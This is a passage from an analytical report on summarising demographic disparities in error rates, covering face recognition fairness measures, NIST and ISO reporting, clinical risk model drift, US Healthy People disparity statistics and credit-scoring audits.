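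Ratios of error rates are even less stable, as with the ratio margins for face recognition described earlier. If ten groups of 500 cases each have a true error rate of 0.02, a typical sample has about 5 errors in the best group and 15 in the worst. That is a ratio of 3, but a max-min gap of only 0.02. As with the gap, splitting a group can increase the ratio but never reduce it. If one group has no errors in a given month, the ratio for that month is undefined and cannot be plotted.

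Dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean instead of the lowest rate makes the measure steadier. If the best group's rate in the table fell from 0.02 to 0.002, the highest rate over the lowest would rise from 6 to 60, but the highest over the geometric mean would rise only from 3.1 to 5.6. With 50 groups, the same tenfold fall in one group's rate would raise the ratio to the geometric mean by about 5%. But if any group's rate is zero, the geometric mean is also zero and the ratio is undefined, however many groups there are.

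### The audit of 126 face recognition algorithms

A face verification system can make false matches or false non-matches, so a single summary of its fairness has to combine two sets of group rates. According to Idiap's *Fairness Discrepancy Rate*, software documentation from a Swiss research institute, a system is fair if all groups have the same false match rate and the same false non-match rate at a given decision threshold. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) measures how close a system comes to this. Let A be the max-min gap in false match rates, B the max-min gap in false non-match rates, and α a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how much false matches matter. Then

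FDR = 1 − [αA + (1 − α)B]

and a value of 1 means that there are no gaps. Scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed the Inequity Rate (IR), which divides instead:

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

where FMR and FNMR are the false match and false non-match rates. Here too a value of 1 means equality, but higher values mean more disparity.

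In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) tested both measures on error rates from 126 commercial and open-source algorithms. NIST had run the algorithms on police mugshots of eight demographic groups and published charts of the error rates in 2019. Howard and colleagues copied the 2,016 rates from the charts by hand and judged the measures by three criteria. It should be easy to see how much each kind of error contributes when the weights are ordinary and the error rates realistic. The scale should have recognisable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum. The measure should also still work when a group has no errors.

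FDR failed the first criterion because false matches are far rarer than false non-matches. For one algorithm, the false non-match rate ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups, while the false match rate ranged from 0.001% to about 0.05%. With equal weights, its FDR is 0.974, and the fifty-fold difference in false match rates accounts for less than 1% of the shortfall from 1. Across the 126 algorithms, over 95% of the FDR values were between 0.9 and 1, and false matches typically contributed as much as false non-matches only when α was about 0.99. A buyer who set α to 0.8 to emphasise false matches would still be choosing almost entirely on false non-matches.

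IR met the first criterion but not the other two. The ratio was typically 40 to 50 for false matches and 4 to 9 for false non-matches, so both kinds of error affected the result. But IR has no upper limit, so it's hard to say what counts as a high value, and it can't be calculated if any group's rate is zero. With equal weights it ranged from 2.4 to 26.4, and with other weights it reached 63.1.

To meet all three criteria, Howard and colleagues proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It replaces the gaps in the FDR formula with Gini coefficients:

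GARBE = αG(FMR) + (1 − α)G(FNMR)

The median coefficient was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, so the two terms are similar in size and α works roughly as a user would expect. GARBE runs from 0 to 1, and with equal weights the algorithms scored from 0.165 to 0.618, about half of that range. The coefficient can still be computed when one group has no errors, but it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when no group has any.

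GARBE doesn't reflect overall performance. For example, a system that declares every pair of faces a non-match has the same error rates in every group. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted each algorithm's GARBE against its overall false non-match rate, and removed any algorithm that another matched or beat on both measures and beat on at least one. Nine of the 126 algorithms remained. The most accurate had a false non-match rate of about 0.0022 and a GARBE of 0.54, while another had a higher false non-match rate, 0.0038, but a lower GARBE, 0.37. The plot doesn't show which of the two is preferable.

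### Measures of spread

The Gini coefficient, the variance, the mean absolute deviation and the generalized entropy index all use every group's value. Lum and colleagues surveyed fairness tools and found the entropy index in software from IBM and LinkedIn, but they found no tool or fairness paper that used the variance.

A measure that uses every group doesn't necessarily rise when more groups do badly. In the earlier biometric example, one system has false match rates of r in six groups and 50r in a seventh, and the other has rates of r, 2r, 3r, 5r, 10r, 20r and 50r. The max-min gap is the same for both. Five groups do worse under the second system and none does better, but the mean absolute deviation rises only from 12.0r to 12.6r. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.88 to 0.70 because the errors are less concentrated in one group, so the second system is fairer by that measure.

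Elobaid and colleagues also object that a standard deviation has no reference point. A group with an error rate of 0.15 does three times as badly as other groups at 0.05, and a group at 0.125 does five times as badly as others at 0.025. The standard deviation is the same in both cases. Their measure divides each group's false match rate by the overall rate and takes the distance from 1, then does the same for false non-matches and adds the two. A group that does better than the overall rate counts as much as one that does worse by the same amount. Like other ratios, the measure works only if the overall error rate isn't too close to zero.

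When group size is fixed, adding groups raises measures of spread much less than it raises the gap. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.8 in every group and each group has 1,000 people. Going from 5 groups to 100 roughly doubles the expected gap, but it raises the average mean absolute deviation only from 0.009 to 0.010 and doesn't change the average variance. In the simulation by Lum and colleagues, the excess in these measures grew with the number of groups because the total was fixed at 5,000 people, so each group was smaller.

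One small group can greatly inflate the uncorrected variance and standard deviation. Adding a group of 40 people to four groups of 2,000 multiplies the expected variance by eleven, so the typical standard deviation more than triples, as does the expected max-min gap. The double-corrected variance removes this excess on average, which is a strong reason to prefer it when some groups are small.

Unlike the gap, measures of spread can rise or fall when an analyst splits or merges groups. If the best group in the opening example consisted of three subgroups with error rates of 0.02 each, listing them separately would lower the mean absolute deviation from 0.035 to 0.027 without any change in how anyone was treated. Howard and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to make a system look fair. In their example, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.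 Merging the first two gives counts of 10 and 10 and a coefficient of zero. That merge lowers the coefficient only because the figures are counts. If they were error rates of 5%, 5% and 10% in groups of equal size, merging the first two would raise the coefficient to 0.33, while merging two groups with different rates would lower it to 0.20. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the groups were defined and how large each one is alongside the measure.

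### When errors are very rare

The best face recognition systems make so few errors that chance can dominate any comparison between groups. The next table shows the Gini coefficient that chance alone would produce among many groups with the same true error rate and the same number of comparisons:

| Average number of errors per group | Gini coefficient from chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
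| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

If only one group has any errors, the coefficient is 1, whether that group has one error or a thousand. A GARBE value is therefore hard to interpret without the number of errors. The max-min gap would be tiny if there were only one error, but it could also be tiny if one group's true error rate were a hundred times another's.

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, show how the measures diverge as a system becomes stricter. They asked multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photographs were to show the same person. For each model they calculated four summaries of the false match rates in four ethnic groups, at several decision thresholds. These are the results for FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model:

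| Overall false match rate | Max-min gap | Highest over lowest | Highest over geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.042 | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.012 | 4.91 | 2.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | infinite | infinite | 0.39 |

The gap shrinks by 95% as the threshold gets stricter, while every other measure shows growing disparity. An organisation that tightened its threshold during the year could therefore report either falling or rising disparity, depending on the measure. Howard and colleagues correct the Gini coefficient for a small number of groups. Öztürk and colleagues don't, so with four groups their coefficient can't exceed 0.75. Two other models reached exactly 0.75 at the strictest threshold, so only one group had a false match rate above zero. The gap was 0.001 for both models, which is a handful of false matches at most, since no group had more than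 about 5,000 comparisons.

Very inaccurate systems can also look fair, because a model that can't tell faces apart in any group has little room to do worse in one of them. On a second set of photographs, a model called Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.02, but was wrong about 49% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. FaceLLM-8B was wrong about 29% of the time and had a coefficient of 0.29.

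Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions* that summaries of error rates are unreliable for very accurate systems. These summaries depend on the few comparisons a system gets wrong at one decision threshold, so a handful of poor photographs can look like demographic bias. Their own results probably include an example. On one set of photographs, two systems had identical summaries for false non-matches, with a Gini coefficient of 0.1500 and a highest rate of 1.6818 times the geometric mean. These are exactly the values produced when one of four groups has twice the error rate of each of the other three. Most likely, each system made only a few errors or the rates were rounded to a single digit.

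Disparity can also be measured by comparing the groups' similarity scores directly, before applying any threshold. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2023) proposes several such measures. One subtracts the average score for pairs that show different people from the average score for pairs that show the same person, then checks whether the result is the same in every group. Every comparison contributes, not only the errors. But Solano and colleagues found that another of these measures missed differences between groups in accurate systems, where errors occur only in the extreme tails of the score distributions.

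One test of these measures used artificial scores. When one group had a longer tail that caused more errors, the score-based measure stayed above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is fair, while the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.3 and the highest error rate was more than twice the geometric mean. When the centre of the distributions shifted but the tails did not, the score-based measure detected the change and the other two barely moved. The measures based on error rates therefore detect the bias that matters at the threshold, provided there are enough errors to count.

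Solano and colleagues, some of whom work for the biometrics company Veridas, propose the Comprehensive Equity Index. It compares the tail and the centre of each score distribution separately, and one version gives the outer 5% of scores four times the weight of the rest. The index uses far more data than a measure based only on errors, since at a false match rate of 0.03%, that tail holds more than 150 comparisons for every false match. But nearly all of those comparisons led to correct decisions, so a difference in the tail may never affect anyone.

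### What NIST publishes and what the ISO standard contains

NIST published a report on ways to summarize demographic differences in July 2022. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the agency added two criteria to the three from Howard and colleagues and found that no measure suited its results perfectly. Its leading candidate was the highest rate divided by the geometric mean. This ratio was nearly always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from about 6 to more than 300 for false matches.

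One of the agency's concerns was to avoid penalising an algorithm for doing extremely well in one group. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 0.000001 and 0.0001 in two groups, and another has 0.001 and 0.002. The first is at least ten times better for everyone, but its ratio is 100 and the other's is 2. Choosing the algorithm with the lower ratio would therefore be a form of levelling down, whereas the max-min gap would favour the first algorithm here. Rates of zero also occur in practice. In Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR max in fight against biometric bias*, the vendor Paravision says it is one of three companies in the top 25 whose best group had no false matches.

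NIST now publishes several summaries side by side. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its continuing face recognition tests, calls them draft measures. For false matches, the table last updated in March 2025 covers 50 combinations of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It lists for each algorithm:

- the lowest and highest rates in any combination, and the ratio between them
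- the highest rate over the arithmetic mean and over the geometric mean
- the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale
- the Gini coefficient
- five ratios between particular groups, such as women and men, or people over 65 and people aged 20 to 35

The max-min gap isn't among these, but a reader can calculate it from the lowest and highest rates. NIST describes its Gini coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean. Taken literally, that is twice the usual coefficient, so anyone comparing it with a figure from elsewhere should check the formula first.

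With so many groups and such rare errors, at least one group is likely to have no errors. NIST sets each threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003. If that were the true rate in all 50 combinations and each had 100,000 comparisons, the average would be three false matches per combination, and there would be a 92% chance of at least one combination having none. The ratio would then be infinite even though the algorithm treated everyone alike. NIST's separate ratios between particular groups are more robust because each averages over 10 or 25 combinations, but they use geometric means, so a single zero still makes the whole average zero.

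The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). It describes the difference and ratio between error rates for two groups, and the Gini coefficient and the largest error rate relative to the geometric mean for more than two. It also covers sample size and uncertainty, but not how to find the causes of a difference. As Öztürk and colleagues note, it doesn't prescribe a single number for fairness.

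Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, reported that a draft of the standard already contained the same two measures for several groups, that it was still unclear how to handle error rates of zero, and that measures combining false matches with false non-matches were "now deprecated". The published standard includes such combined measures only in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. This limits the role of GARBE, even though two of its inventors, Howard and Sirotin, co-edited the standard, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*. The text is likely to change, since ISO/IEC registered a revision as a new project in January 2025, three months after publication.

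### Weighting groups by size

None of these measures takes account of how many people are in each group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) proposed one that does in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They wanted to protect very large numbers of subgroups, including every combination of several attributes. If sᵍ is subgroup g's share of the cases that the base metric counts, Mᵍ its value and M the value for everyone, a model passes when

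sᵍ × |Mᵍ − M| ≤ γ

for every subgroup, where γ is a limit that the analyst chooses.

If the four groups with error rates of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.12 are equally large, the overall rate is 0.05 and the worst group's weighted disparity is 0.25 × 0.07 = 0.0175. If their shares are instead 40%, 30%, 29% and 1%, the overall rate is 0.027 and the worst group's weighted disparity is only 0.0009. The best group now has the largest weighted disparity, 0.0028, because it is so big. With γ set at 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of cases can never fail, even if the model is wrong about all of its members. Molina and Loiseau object to this consequence.

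In return, the criterion is much less sensitive to noise in small groups. If all groups have the same true accuracy of 0.8 and the sample contains 5,000 people, the weighted disparity due to chance is typically 0.0028 for a group with half the people and 0.0006 for a group with 1% of them. Adding thousands of tiny subgroups therefore inflates the maximum weighted disparity far less than the max-min gap. The criterion also works when a group has no errors, and it doesn't change when every group's rate rises by the same amount.

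The largest weighted disparity does change with the population, however. If the worst group grows from 1% to 10% of cases and the other three have 30% each, it triples from 0.0028 to 0.0084, although every group's error rate is the same as before. The max-min gap stays at 0.10. Weighting by group size helps show how many people a disparity affects, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model has changed.

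Kotwal and Marcel discuss how to weight group results in an average. Weighting groups in proportion to their size gives too little influence to the small groups for which a system is most likely to be unfair, while weighting them in inverse proportion gives too much influence to groups with hardly any data. They propose a compromise that gives the most weight to moderately small groups. If four groups have shares of 40%, 30%, 29% and 1%, the smallest gets 1% of the total weight under proportional weighting, 91% under inverse weighting and 30% under their formula. Even 30% is a lot for a group that would have 50 members in a sample of 5,000.

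### Worst-group performance

Some analysts drop comparisons between groups altogether and report the result for the group that does worst. In the opening example this is an error rate of 0.12. A developer can also train a model to make this number as low as possible:

choose the model h that minimizes the maximum over groups g of errorᵍ(h)

Minimax fairness minimizes the error of the worst-off group. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to achieve it, which treats training as a game between two players. In each round, one player fits a model to the weighted data, and the other raises the weights of the groups with the highest errors. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all rounds.

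Summarizing disparity by the worst group's result gives no reason for levelling down, because harming the best group never improves that result. But it doesn't forbid levelling down either. Suppose no model can achieve an error rate below 0.12 in one group, perhaps because that group's records are unreliable. A model with an error rate of 0.12 in every group then scores as well as one with 0.12 in that group and 0.02 in the others. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) avoids this by also requiring that no group could do better without another doing worse.

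Noise inflates the worst group's error rate, but only about half as much as it inflates the gap, because the gap includes chance errors in both the highest and lowest rates. With ten groups of 500 people and a true error rate of 0.2 in each, the highest measured rate averages about 0.23. A very small group can still dominate the result. A group with no errors doesn't affect it unless all the groups have none.

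The worst group's error rate changes both when all rates halve and when all rise by 0.05, unlike every other summary in the opening table. A team that tracks it will notice when performance declines across all groups, even if the gap stays the same. But it doesn't measure disparity by itself, since a rate of 0.12 could come from a model that fails one group or from one that is equally poor for everyone. Reporting the overall error rate or the gap as well distinguishes the two cases.

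### Publishing the whole table

A reader can calculate any of these summaries from the full list of group results but cannot recover the list from a summary. NIST published its rates for individual groups in 2019, before Idiap proposed FDR in 2020 and NIST's own scientists proposed IR in 2021. Howard and colleagues used those rates in their audit to test both measures, find their weaknesses and design another. They could not have done this if NIST had published only a max-min gap for each algorithm.

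The same applies to an organisation that tracks one model for years. It may later merge two age groups, switch from a gap to a ratio or adopt a correction for noise. If it has kept the old group results, it can recalculate the whole series instead of starting a new one.

The table needs to give counts as well as rates. An error rate of 0.12 could mean 6 errors in 50 cases or 1,200 in 10,000, and readers need the counts to work out the uncertainty or combine groups correctly. For systems with a decision threshold, the table also needs to state the threshold, and ideally give results at several. Howard and colleagues had data for only one threshold per algorithm, and only for false matches between people of the same demographic group. They ask testers to publish more data.

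A long table is harder to read than a single number, which was the original reason for using summaries, but an organisation can keep the table and put a summary above it. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* advises that understanding inequality often takes several summary measures and that interpreting them requires familiarity with the underlying group data. A long table also makes it easy for readers to pick whichever difference suits their argument, and very small counts may identify individuals. For small counts, an organisation can combine several periods before publishing and keep the monthly figures internally to recalculate the series.

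## What long-running records of gaps show

Few organisations have published group results for the same model or population over many years. Two of the most informative records come from American health care. One covers surgical risk models over ten years but compares only two groups at a time. The other contains true max-min gaps for hundreds of health statistics but mostly compares two dates.

### Surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023

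Davis and colleagues studied 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients in hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Using operations from 2013, they trained three random forests (models that combine many decision trees) to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then ran the models on every quarter from 2014 to September 2023 and compared Black patients with white patients and women with men.

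Their gaps have a sign, because they always subtract the advantaged group's value from the disadvantaged group's. The table shows some of the gaps in the 2013 test data, with 95% intervals:

| | Black minus white | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Death, accuracy | 0.020 (0.007 to 0.031) | 0.125 (0.112 to 0.137) |
| Death, true positive rate | 0.054 (−0.051 to 0.156) | 0.086 (−0.225 to 0.215) |
| Readmission, accuracy | −0.005 (−0.019 to 0.008) | 0.096 (0.080 to 0.113) |
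| Readmission, true positive rate | 0.020 (−0.024 to 0.061) | −0.138 (−0.222 to −0.073) |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) | 0.090 (0.078 to 0.102) |
| Pneumonia, true positive rate | 0.034 (−0.052 to 0.114) | −0.179 (−0.344 to −0.014) |

The pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it detected was 18 points lower for women. Only about 2% of patients develop pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model raises false alarms. This pattern is expected when both groups share a threshold, because women had fewer complications than men.

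Over the ten years, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, and the gap widened (p < 0.01). The model was initially 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so that lead must have disappeared before the model became less accurate for them than for white patients. An unsigned gap would have narrowed at first, and a monitoring team might have mistaken that for an improvement.

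The same model's calibration gap by sex narrowed. Davis and colleagues measured calibration by the average distance between predicted risks and observed complication rates. This distance stayed about the same for women and grew for men, so the gap narrowed only because calibration got worse for men. Meanwhile, the accuracy gap between women and men widened, so the two base metrics showed opposite trends for the same groups. The readmission model deteriorated more overall than the other two, but its gaps by race stayed stable.

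Davis and colleagues didn't correct for the number of trends they tested, though they used a stricter significance level of 1% instead of 5%. Nine metrics, three outcomes, two comparisons and two versions of each model give 108 possible trends in gaps. At the 1% level, about one of these would be significant by chance alone. The main trends are therefore unlikely to be flukes, but an isolated one could be.

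### What updating did to the gaps

The second version of each model was updated. A drift detector monitored calibration across all patients, and when calibration got worse, a statistical test determined whether to leave the model alone or apply one of three kinds of recalibration. The death model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Each recalibration adjusts everyone's predicted risks with the same formula, so it can't target a problem that affects only one group.

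| Gap | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, by race | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by race | Widened | Widened |
| Readmission accuracy, by sex | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Death accuracy, by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia calibration, by sex | Narrowed | Stable |

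The paper is inconsistent about whether updating affected the pneumonia accuracy gap by sex. According to the results section, updating had no effect on the gap, but according to the discussion, it relieved some of the drift. The statistical test supports the results section, since the difference in trend between the two versions had a p-value above 0.7.

In the last row, the updated model ended with a larger calibration gap than the original. Davis and colleagues count this as a case where updating undid a gain in fairness. But updating improved calibration for both sexes, and more for men, who make up 91% of the patients. This is the reverse of levelling down, because the model with the larger gap was better calibrated for both sexes.

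Updating also had a trade-off that the accuracy gap doesn't show. It restored the readmission model's overall accuracy but lowered the true positive rate below its 2013 level, so the model missed more of the patients who later returned to hospital.

### Why the study has no max-min gap by race

The study compares only Black and white patients because the other racial groups were too small for quarterly results. The data from 2014 onwards include 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, about 290 per quarter. An overall death rate of 1% would mean roughly three deaths per quarter, far too few to estimate a true positive rate. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations and five deaths per quarter.

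Estimating accuracy takes fewer patients than estimating a true positive rate, because accuracy counts every patient and not only those with the condition. For Native American patients, a yearly accuracy of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.012, which is nearly as large as the initial racial gap in the pneumonia model but small enough to detect a difference of several percentage points. It was therefore probably feasible to measure yearly max-min gaps in accuracy across four racial groups, but measuring gaps in true positive rates would have required combining many years of data.

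Even the results for women are noisy, with fewer than 40 deaths in about 3,700 operations per quarter. The initial interval for the gap in the death model's true positive rate runs from −0.225 to 0.215, so the rate for women could have been much lower or much higher than the rate for men.

### Disparities in 506 health objectives

US health statistics contain the largest record of max-min gaps. The Healthy People programme tracks its national objectives, such as reducing deaths from HIV, by race, income and other characteristics. *Examining Progress Toward Elimination of Racial and Ethnic Health Disparities* (Huang, Bassig and colleagues, 2022) compares the first and last available figures for 506 objectives. The data come from 68 sources and cover 2001 to 2018, with a median of eight years between the two dates. Every objective has results for white, Black and Hispanic people, and some cover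 up to seven groups. The paper uses only groups with data at both dates, so adding or dropping a group could not change the gap.

The analysis used three measures: the max-min gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and a summary ratio that compares the best group with the average of the others. For 469 objectives, a change counted if it was statistically significant at the 5% level. The other 37 had no standard errors, so any change of at least 10% counted.

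| Measure | Narrowed | Little or no detectable change | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min gap | 72 (14.2%) | 389 (76.9%) | 45 (8.9%) |
| Highest over lowest | 56 (11.1%) | 420 (83.3%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Summary ratio | 21 (4.2%) | 465 (92.1%) | 19 (3.8%) |

All three measures led to the same conclusion for 75.6% of objectives, which Huang and colleagues describe as relatively high agreement. But because "no detectable change" was by far the most common conclusion, the measures would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance alone. The published counts imply that at least one measure detected a change for more than 120 objectives, but all three detected the same kind of change for at most 21.

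Most disagreements arose because one measure detected a change and another didn't. The max-min gap and the ratio of extremes gave opposite verdicts, one narrowing and the other widening, for eight objectives. One of them was deaths from synthetic opioids. The gap and the ratio together determine the highest and lowest rates, so they show what happened in this case and in two others. Rates and gaps are per 100,000 people:

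| | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Max-min gap | Highest over lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioid deaths | 0.24 → 3.7 | 1.3 → 11.9 | 1.1 → 8.1 | 5.5 → 3.2 |
| HIV deaths | 0.46 → 0.32 | 17.6 → 6.9 | 17.1 → 6.6 | 38 → 21 |
| New hepatitis C cases | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 1.1 | 0.10 → 0.79 | 1.7 → 3.4 |

Opioid deaths rose about ninefold in the worst group and fifteenfold in the best, so the ratio between them fell while the gap grew to more than seven times its original size. Saying the disparity narrowed would be technically correct but badly misleading. For HIV, all three measures narrowed because the highest death rate fell by more than half.

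Hepatitis C had the largest percentage increase in the max-min gap of any objective, 689%, but the gap started close to zero and grew by only 0.7 cases per 100,000. Ranking gaps by percentage change, as Huang and colleagues do, allows comparisons between objectives measured in different units, but it tends to place objectives higher if their groups started out nearly equal.

### More real change or more noise

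The group with the best rate changed between the two dates for 187 objectives (37.0%). The group with the worst rate may have changed for others, so at least 37.0% of the max-min gaps compare a different pair of groups at each date.

Some of these changes were probably due to chance. People of two or more races had the best rate in 28 objectives at the start but kept it in only nine, and American Indians and Alaska Natives kept it in 10 of 24. Where a data source combined Asians and Pacific Islanders into one larger group, that group kept the best rate in 52 of 57. Noise in small groups would produce this pattern, but the comparison is only suggestive because the categories appear in different objectives.

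The largest narrowing in the max-min gap may also be an artefact. The gap between groups fell from 91 percentage points to about 5 for the share of heart attack patients who had a blocked artery opened within 90 minutes of reaching hospital. Huang and colleagues couldn't calculate the ratio for this objective because one of the rates was zero. Most likely, no one in one group was treated in time at the first date, which would suggest that the group had very few patients.

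The max-min gap detected 117 changes, the ratio of extremes 84 and the summary ratio 40. Even if nothing had changed, a sound test at the 5% level would have flagged about 23 of the 469 objectives with standard errors. At most 37 of the gap's 117 changes can come from objectives without standard errors, so at least 80 were statistically significant, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that many. The summary ratio's 40 changes are not clearly more than chance and the 10% rule could together produce.

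Measures based on extremes might detect more changes because they are more sensitive to real ones. If only the worst of seven groups changes, the average of the six groups other than the best moves by a sixth as much. But these measures might also detect more because one noisy group can move them a long way. Huang and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows which disparities truly changed. Two dates per objective are also too few to show whether a change lasted. The significance tests treat the order of the groups as certain, so their true false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 5%.

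The max-min gap uses subtraction instead of division and two groups instead of all of them, so comparing it with the summary ratio doesn't isolate the effect of using only two groups. A fair test of that effect would compare two ratios or two differences. The ratio of extremes did detect twice as many changes as the summary ratio, but the report has no summary difference to compare with the max-min gap. An analyst could learn more by randomly splitting one year's survey data in half and comparing the halves, because any change a measure detected between them would be noise.

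### New methods for Healthy People 2030

In a 2024 methods report, Talih, Huang and Allan Uribe describe how the programme measures disparities in the current decade. The programme now uses six measures instead of four, including a summary difference, so that every ratio has a matching difference. It also covers more characteristics, such as age, health insurance and veteran status.

The other main change is that the resampling procedure described earlier now also supplies the standard errors. In an example from the report, three groups have rates of 39.0%, 45.5% and 46.5%, with standard errors of 3, 2 and 6 points, so the gap is 7.5 points. The old formula uses only the highest and lowest groups and gives a standard error of 6.7 points, so the gap isn't significant. Resampling also takes account of the middle group, which makes a high maximum likely even if the top group's true rate is lower.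 The standard error might then be 4.5 points, which would make the gap significant.

This conclusion is too strong. If all three groups had the same true rate, noise at these standard errors would still produce an average gap of 6.6 points, so a gap of 7.5 is weak evidence of a real difference. The new method measures the gap's variability better, but it still compares the gap with zero rather than with the gap expected from noise alone.

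The report also contains five years of suicide rates, one of the few records with more than two dates. Rates are per 100,000 people, adjusted for age:

| Group | 2018 | 2022 | Change in % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 22.3 | 27.1 | 21.7 (8.4 to 36.6) |
| White | 18.1 | 17.6 | −2.9 (−4.3 to −1.4) |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 11.9 | 14.3 | 20.3 (−11.6 to 63.7) |
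| Two or more races | 9.0 | 10.5 | 17.1 (3.5 to 32.6) |
| Hispanic | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 (4.5 to 13.5) |
| Black | 7.3 | 8.9 | 23.3 (17.4 to 29.4) |
| Asian | 6.7 | 6.9 | 2.1 (−5.3 to 10.0) |
| Max-min gap | 15.5 | 20.2 | 30.2 |

The max-min gap was 15.8 in 2019, 17.5 in 2020 and 21.3 in 2021. Most of that increase came between 2020 and 2021, and the gap then narrowed slightly. The gap grew by 4.7 from 2018 to 2022, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 7.6 based on the standard errors. Noise in the ranking has little effect here, because American Indians and Alaska Natives had the highest rate every year and Asians the lowest, both by several standard errors.

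The max-min gap reflects the worsening crisis among American Indians and Alaska Natives but does not reflect the 23% increase among Black people, whose rate stayed well inside the range. The gap would have been 20.2 even if the rate among Black people hadn't changed. The summary difference, which rose from 5.9 to 7.6, does reflect that increase. In the same data, the difference between white and Asian people narrowed from 11.4 to 10.7.

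### Whether the tracking continues

Healthy People 2030 was still running in 2026. In June, its disparities page still described the max-min gap and the resampling method. The US Department of Health and Human Services took comments on new objectives until July 16, according to Michigan State Medical Society's *Healthy People 2030 Seeks Public Comment on New Health Objectives*. This evidence does not show that new gap figures are being published on schedule.

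The data behind the gaps are less secure. According to a notice in *Objectives and Data*, from ODPHP, the federal office that runs the programme, a court ordered the department to restore the website to its version of January 29, 2025. *Disappearing Federal Data*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how the Trump administration took federal data offline and deleted sociodemographic variables from data sets. Meador (2026), in *Erosion at US agencies hinders flow of crucial health data*, reports that firings and confusion threaten the work of the National Center for Health Statistics, which calculates the gaps. If a source stops recording race, the Center can no longer use it to calculate gaps by race, and if the source drops one group, the gap can appear to narrow.

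Even without disruption, the record will be sparse. At launch, CDC required each core objective to have a baseline and the assurance of at least two more data points during the decade. Three points can show a large change but not when it happened. The previous decade's results can still be reanalyzed using an archived CDC file, *Healthy People 2020 Overview of Health Disparities*, which covers 611 objectives and every population characteristic in the official analysis.

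### Credit scoring across test years

Machine learning has few comparable records. Facchini's repeated audit of GPT-4.1 covers six origins at three dates, but spans only 13 months. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) uses lending data from 2015 to 2024. The model for each test year learned from all earlier years. Across the test years, the gap between racial groups ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 in positive prediction rates and from 0.01 to 0.08 in true positive rates. Both gaps changed most in 2020 and 2021, when unemployment in the data rose from about 5% to more than 15%.

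The paper describes these years as a simulated recession, so they aren't a record of real lending. John doesn't give uncertainty intervals or group sizes for the yearly gaps, so readers can't tell how much of their movement was noise.

A gap of 0.01 to 0.03 is also larger than it sounds. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of defaulters they flag with the share of flagged borrowers who default, were mostly below 0.07. With default rates between 15% and 23%, such a model flags only about 4% of defaulters and perhaps 2% of all borrowers. A gap of two percentage points could then mean that the model flags one group at several times the rate of another.

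John also adjusted decision thresholds for each group, which reduced the average gap in positive predictions by 0.026 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.035) without changing how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. Because the model makes so few positive predictions, equalizing them across groups is fairly easy and may not help borrowers much.

### Language models trained on their own text

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. The rounds imitate a future in which models learn from a web full of machine-written text, though they don't correspond to calendar time. After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies of people in 28 professions and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician.

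For each profession, the researchers subtracted women's true positive rate from men's, then averaged the squares of the 28 differences. Like a max-min gap, this measure combines many group results into one number. Its scale is unclear. The initial score of 13.18 would mean a typical difference of about 13 percentage points if the researchers took a square root at the end, as is common, but less than 4 points if they followed their own definition and didn't.

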